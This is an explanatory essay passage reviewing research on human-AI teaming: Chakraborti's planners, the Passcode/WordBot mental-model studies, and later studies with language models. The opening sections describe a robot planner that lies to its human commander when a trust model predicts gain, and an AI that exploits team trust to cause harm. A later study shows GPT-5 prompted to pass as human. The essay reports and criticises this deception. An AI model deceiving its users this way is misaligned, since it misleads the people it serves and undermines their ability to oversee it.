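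The robot would have trouble estimating any of these numbers. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Kambhampati and two colleagues ask how anyone could guarantee that a lie will help the team. (Chakraborti was not a co-author, but the book draws heavily on his work.) Even a robot with better sensors than its partner may have a faulty reading, outdated information or a gap in its reasoning. For example, the commander might respond to the lie about the door by sending a second team away from victims it could have reached. Kambhampati and his colleagues also suggest that people may judge a robot much more harshly for a lie that goes wrong than for an honest mistake. They didn't test this, but if it is true, a planner that estimates T from people's reactions to ordinary errors will lie too often.

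A deeper problem with leaving honesty to a model of trust is that the formula penalizes the robot only when a lie is discovered, so the robot can improve its result by lying only to people who are unlikely to check. A trust model can also help an AI built to do harm. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) found that 25 teams of three people scored lower when an AI that modelled their trust worked against them, although the drop was statistically significant for only one of the AI's two versions. The teams learned to distrust the AI only after it had done considerable harm.

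### Developers' rules and researchers' responsibility

Some AI developers have since published their own answers to the question in the 2019 title. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets a higher standard of honesty than many people expect of each other. It rules out even white lies such as claiming to love a disliked gift, as well as false impressions created by technically true statements. Under the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should by default avoid misleading users, whether by making false statements or by withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding.

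Under either rule, the robot couldn't lie about the door to save time. The rules are broader than the honesty condition because they also cover misleading omissions. But they are instructions in ordinary language, not limits on a planner's search.

At the end of the 2018 essay, Chakraborti switches to "I" to reflect on developing the algorithms behind the three cases. He designed them with good intentions, to help AI systems explain their decisions and work better with people, but thought he would be "remiss" not to consider what else they could be used to do. He asks researchers to recognise their scientific responsibility and to reflect on algorithms that could have real-life consequences, intended or not. He also marvels, as a "young researcher", at machines entering territory that people might otherwise consider unethical.

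The 2019 version keeps this passage but changes "I" to "we". The companion paper from the same year says that anyone who deploys these techniques must show legitimate gains from them over repeated interactions with the same people, a requirement that is easier to check.

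## How people model an AI partner: the word-game study and later work

Chakraborti's planners depend on an estimate of how the human pictures the AI, which planning researchers write as M^R_h. Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues studied such pictures directly in *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (2020), by having people play a word game with an AI and asking them how they thought it worked. Chakraborti was not an author. Katy Gero was at Columbia University and her co-authors were at IBM, where Chakraborti also worked. In 2023 he published a separate study of users' mental models with a larger IBM team that included three of Gero's co-authors, Qian Pan, Casey Dugan and James Johnson.

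### Passcode and WordBot

The game, Passcode, has two players. The giver gives one-word hints for a target word, and the guesser guesses after each hint. Gero, Ruis and colleagues introduced a demonstration of the game with an example in which the giver starts with "toast" and the guesser tries "bread". The players win together if the guesser finds the word, so each has to work out how the other connects words.

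Gero and colleagues trained one neural network to give hints and another to guess. Both networks started from data on which words people associate with each other and could draw on a database of everyday facts. The networks then improved through reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards by trial and error. The researchers focused their analysis on the hint-giver, WordBot.

To judge whether players understood WordBot, the researchers needed a conceptual model, an accurate account of the system that experts work out deliberately. A description of the network and its training wouldn't have been enough. For example, WordBot's hints for "paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant". These may have some basis, since there is a Paris in Texas and a genus of plants with the same name. But someone who knew only WordBot's design would probably have expected "France", because the database contains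 plenty about the French city, including that it is the capital and has the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre.

Gero and colleagues therefore combined what they knew of the design with an analysis of actual games. Their conceptual model has three parts:

| Part | What it covers | What they found in WordBot |
|---|---|---|
| Global behaviour | How the system plays over a whole game or several | It keeps nothing from past rounds, rarely adjusts its hints after a wrong guess, and has no explicit strategy for ordering hints |
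| Knowledge distribution | How well it does on different topics | Nothing on pop culture; 35% of hints about places are bad, against 11% about food |
| Local behaviour | What individual hints are like | 29% synonyms and 11% antonyms; hints reflect several senses of a word; 4% of games contain a hint with little relation to the target |

The 4% looks too low compared with the figures for places and food. Presumably a hint can be related to the target and still be bad, such as "city" for Paris.

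### What players believed

In the first study, 11 people from IBM played alone or in pairs while thinking aloud. They gave hints in five games and guessed in five, with at most ten guesses per game. The researchers sorted 100 remarks by theme. The most common theme, at 18%, was surprise at an unexpected move, including distress and distrust.

Some players responded to these surprises by thinking they were stupid for not understanding a hint, and kept justifying WordBot's choices even when they looked back at hints that clearly hadn't helped. Others blamed WordBot immediately and were slow to consider that they might have misread the hint. Antonyms caused some of the confusion, because a player who expected only synonyms could mistake a reasonable hint for an error. Players often changed their minds about WordBot when they learned the target word.

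Only 2% of the remarks explicitly considered the AI's perspective. In one exchange, a player objected that nobody would offer "give" as a hint for "marriage", and another replied, "Maybe a bot would."

In the second study, 89 people from Mechanical Turk played online as guessers, with WordBot as the giver. Participants played either 5 or 10 rounds, with up to five guesses in each, and then rated statements about how WordBot worked. Gero and colleagues classed participants who won at least as often as the median player as winners and the rest as losers.

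| Statement about WordBot | Winners' mean | Losers' mean | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts hints to guesses | 3.9 | 4.6 | .02 |
| Remembers past games | 3.6 | 4.4 | .01 |
| Knows about pop culture | 3.7 | 4.3 | .16 |
| Knows about places | 4.2 | 4.8 | .09 |
| Knows about food | 4.4 | 4.8 | .26 |
| Gives many synonyms | 5.0 | 5.1 | .62 |
| Gives many antonyms | 3.5 | 4.6 | .01 |

A mean of 5.1 rules out a five-point scale. Gero and colleagues describe winners as unsure or doubtful about the first two statements, which would fit a seven-point scale with its midpoint at 4. So winners were less inclined than losers to believe that WordBot kept anything from earlier rounds, but they hadn't worked out that it kept nothing.

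A false belief about WordBot could plausibly make a player lose the game. Suppose the target is "bread", the first hint is "toast", the player guesses "butter" and the next hint is "flour". A player who thinks WordBot adjusts its hints will read "flour" as a comment on "butter", while one who doesn't will look for a word that fits both hints. One participant in the first study came to the second approach while playing: "I guess I need to look at all four of these equally."

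But winning or losing could also have shaped what people thought of the AI. The researchers separated winners from losers after the games, and people who kept losing may have decided that the AI was following a clever pattern they had missed. A third factor, such as how much attention people paid, could also have affected both their results and their answers. Familiarity with word games, machine learning or coding didn't predict how often people won, so those explanations are less likely.

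Losers also gave higher ratings on all seven statements. They may have overestimated WordBot, as Gero and colleagues conclude, or they may have been more inclined to agree with any statement. The near tie on synonyms is weak evidence against the second explanation. On antonyms, it isn't obvious which group was right, because that depends on whether 11% counts as "many". None of the three results reported as significant (p = .01, .01 and .02) would meet a strict correction for seven comparisons, which requires a p-value below about .007.

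People who played 10 rounds didn't differ significantly from those who played 5 on any statement. This is only weak evidence that practice doesn't help, because with about 45 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more. The extra rounds may also have taught players little about WordBot's memory, since each round had a new target word and players had no obvious way to check what WordBot remembered.

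WordBot was a small system even for its time, and the specific mistakes don't carry over to current chatbots, which can normally use what a person said earlier in a conversation. But *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a study of AI writing assistants, still draws on the three-part scheme. The losers' apparent mistake also points to a gap in Chakraborti's account of explanation. They seem to have misunderstood how their partner chose its next move, while Chakraborti's examples correct facts about the task, such as whether a corridor is clear.

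### Better results without better understanding

If accurate beliefs help people win, explaining a system to its users should improve their results. Brachman, Pan and 12 colleagues, including Chakraborti, tested this in *Follow the Successful Herd* (2023). Their system turns a one-sentence request into a small program in which one event triggers other actions. For example, the program might create a Dropbox file when a new Slack message arrives. The system parses the sentence, matches its words to a database of applications and actions, and uses an AI planner to put the steps in order.

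Brachman and colleagues analysed data from 252 people on Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw pictures of three such programs and had up to five attempts at writing a sentence that would produce each one. The researchers assigned participants at random to one of seven groups:

- One group saw only the program that their sentence had produced.
- Three groups also saw explanations of the system: the words it had used, the closest alternatives with their scores, or both.
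- Three groups instead saw advice drawn from earlier users' attempts: words to change or remove, words and phrases to add, or both.

When a first attempt failed, people who saw words to add recovered more often than those who saw words to remove or either single explanation of the system. But Brachman and colleagues report no significant advantage over the group that saw no explanation. The suggestions also came from people who had attempted the same task, so they could contain part of the answer. The researchers acknowledge that a real system wouldn't know which task its user had in mind.

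Participants then rated three true and three false statements about the system from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The true statements each averaged 4.1, but the false ones averaged between 3.4 and 3.7, so people leaned towards believing those as well. The false statement they agreed with most was that the order of the input always relates to the order of the steps.

These ratings didn't differ significantly between the types of explanation. The people who saw words to add had produced more correct programs than several other groups, but they didn't show a better understanding of the system. Experience did matter. People who had used similar systems ten or more times gave more accurate ratings than those who had used them four to ten times.

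In their own words, 59% of participants correctly described the system as matching keywords. But this belief could be too general to help, because they could hold it without knowing which words the system would recognise. Some copied labels such as "mailmessage" from the picture when the system needed an ordinary word such as "email".

So an accurate mental model may be neither necessary nor sufficient for good results, at least over three short tasks. Brachman and colleagues didn't test Chakraborti's own method of explanation, model reconciliation. They cite it as one way to explain the planner's part of the work, but their explanations covered only how the system processed the sentence.

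### Language models as partners

The largest recent study of the question, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), reanalysed an existing dataset in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered three questions alone and then nine in conversation with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, two language models from 2024.

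People working alone got 55.5% of answers right. After adjusting for question difficulty and individual ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o added 24 percentage points and Llama added 16. Llama scored only 39% by itself, so people gained from a partner that did worse than they did. They also improved on questions the AI couldn't solve alone, which means they weren't simply copying its answers.

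Skill at answering the questions and skill at working with the AI were partly separate, with a correlation of 0.34. The correlation was 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, whose solo ability the researchers could measure more precisely. To find out what made someone a good partner, Riedl and Weidmann had language models score people's messages for signs of perspective-taking. A high score meant that a person seemed to consider what the AI knew and could do, and adapted their messages accordingly.

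People with higher scores did better with the AI, while the link between scores and results when working alone was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The evidence that these two links differ is weak on the main measure, where the estimated difference is 0.65 on the model's log-odds scale (95% interval 0.02 to 1.26). On a narrower measure of perspective-taking, the estimated difference is 1.53 (0.48 to 2.57).

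When someone showed more perspective-taking than usual on a question, the AI's responses tended to be better. Differences in people's experience with chatbots can't easily explain this, since a person's experience hardly changes from one question to the next. But the perspective-taking scores come from the same messages that produced the responses, and, as Riedl and Weidmann point out, a well-specified message might get a better response whether or not its writer had thought about the AI's knowledge. Nobody in the study was assigned to take the AI's perspective, so it can't show that doing so causes better results.

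The scores also measure something different from the ratings in the Passcode study, where Gero and colleagues asked whether people's beliefs about the AI were true. Riedl and Weidmann measured whether people seemed to be thinking about the AI at all, and someone can think carefully about it and still be wrong.

Being able to question the AI may help make a partnership work. Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to a second dataset of 1,621 people, in which those working with an AI received fixed advice with explanations but couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people working alone. This may help explain a pattern that *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) draws from earlier research: human-AI teams tend to do worse than the AI alone on judgement tasks but gain from working together on creating content.

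Newer models could make perspective-taking more or less valuable. Riedl and Weidmann found that skill at collaborating helped slightly more on questions that the AI tended to get right, and they expect it to help more as models get stronger. But when a model is almost always right on multiple-choice questions, a skilled partner can add little. Any greater benefit would have to come from longer or more open-ended work, which the study didn't cover.

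Other research describes what people get wrong about these systems. Kelly and colleagues (2023) found that people expected AI to perform better than humans and more consistently across types of problems. The second expectation can be wrong, as it was with WordBot, which gave bad hints about places and better ones about food. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes earlier work on an assistant that uses a language model to find information. Its users commonly expected it to follow fixed rules, such as a decision tree or a database lookup, but it chose its tools by probabilistic inference. Users who expect fixed rules have little reason to check a tool choice that worked last time.

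People may also be wrong about whether their partner is an AI. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) studies a game in which partners exchange descriptions. People can develop a shared shorthand with other people, and language models can with other models, but people and models do not develop one together. In one experiment with 142 participants, the researchers instructed some copies of GPT-5 to use analogies and short descriptions, and to shorten the descriptions as the game went on.

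| Partner | Share of participants who believed it was human |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 with ordinary instructions | 12% |
| GPT-5 with instructions to write more like a person | 59% |
| Another person | 84% |

The new instructions made the exchanges shorter and more accurate than those with ordinary GPT-5. The more human style also left most participants with a false belief about their partner. But participants still rated human partners higher on every question in the exit survey.

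An AI can also adapt to what its user already believes, as Chakraborti's robot does when it clears the rubble and takes the expected route. *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2025) tested this with a dialogue system that helps people find information. Users held conflicting mental models of the system, and those with more valid models had more success. Adapting the system's behaviour to fit users' models better made conversations more efficient and successful, even when the system didn't mention the change. The method works only if developers know what their users believe, and estimating M^R_h for Chakraborti's planners involves the same difficulty.
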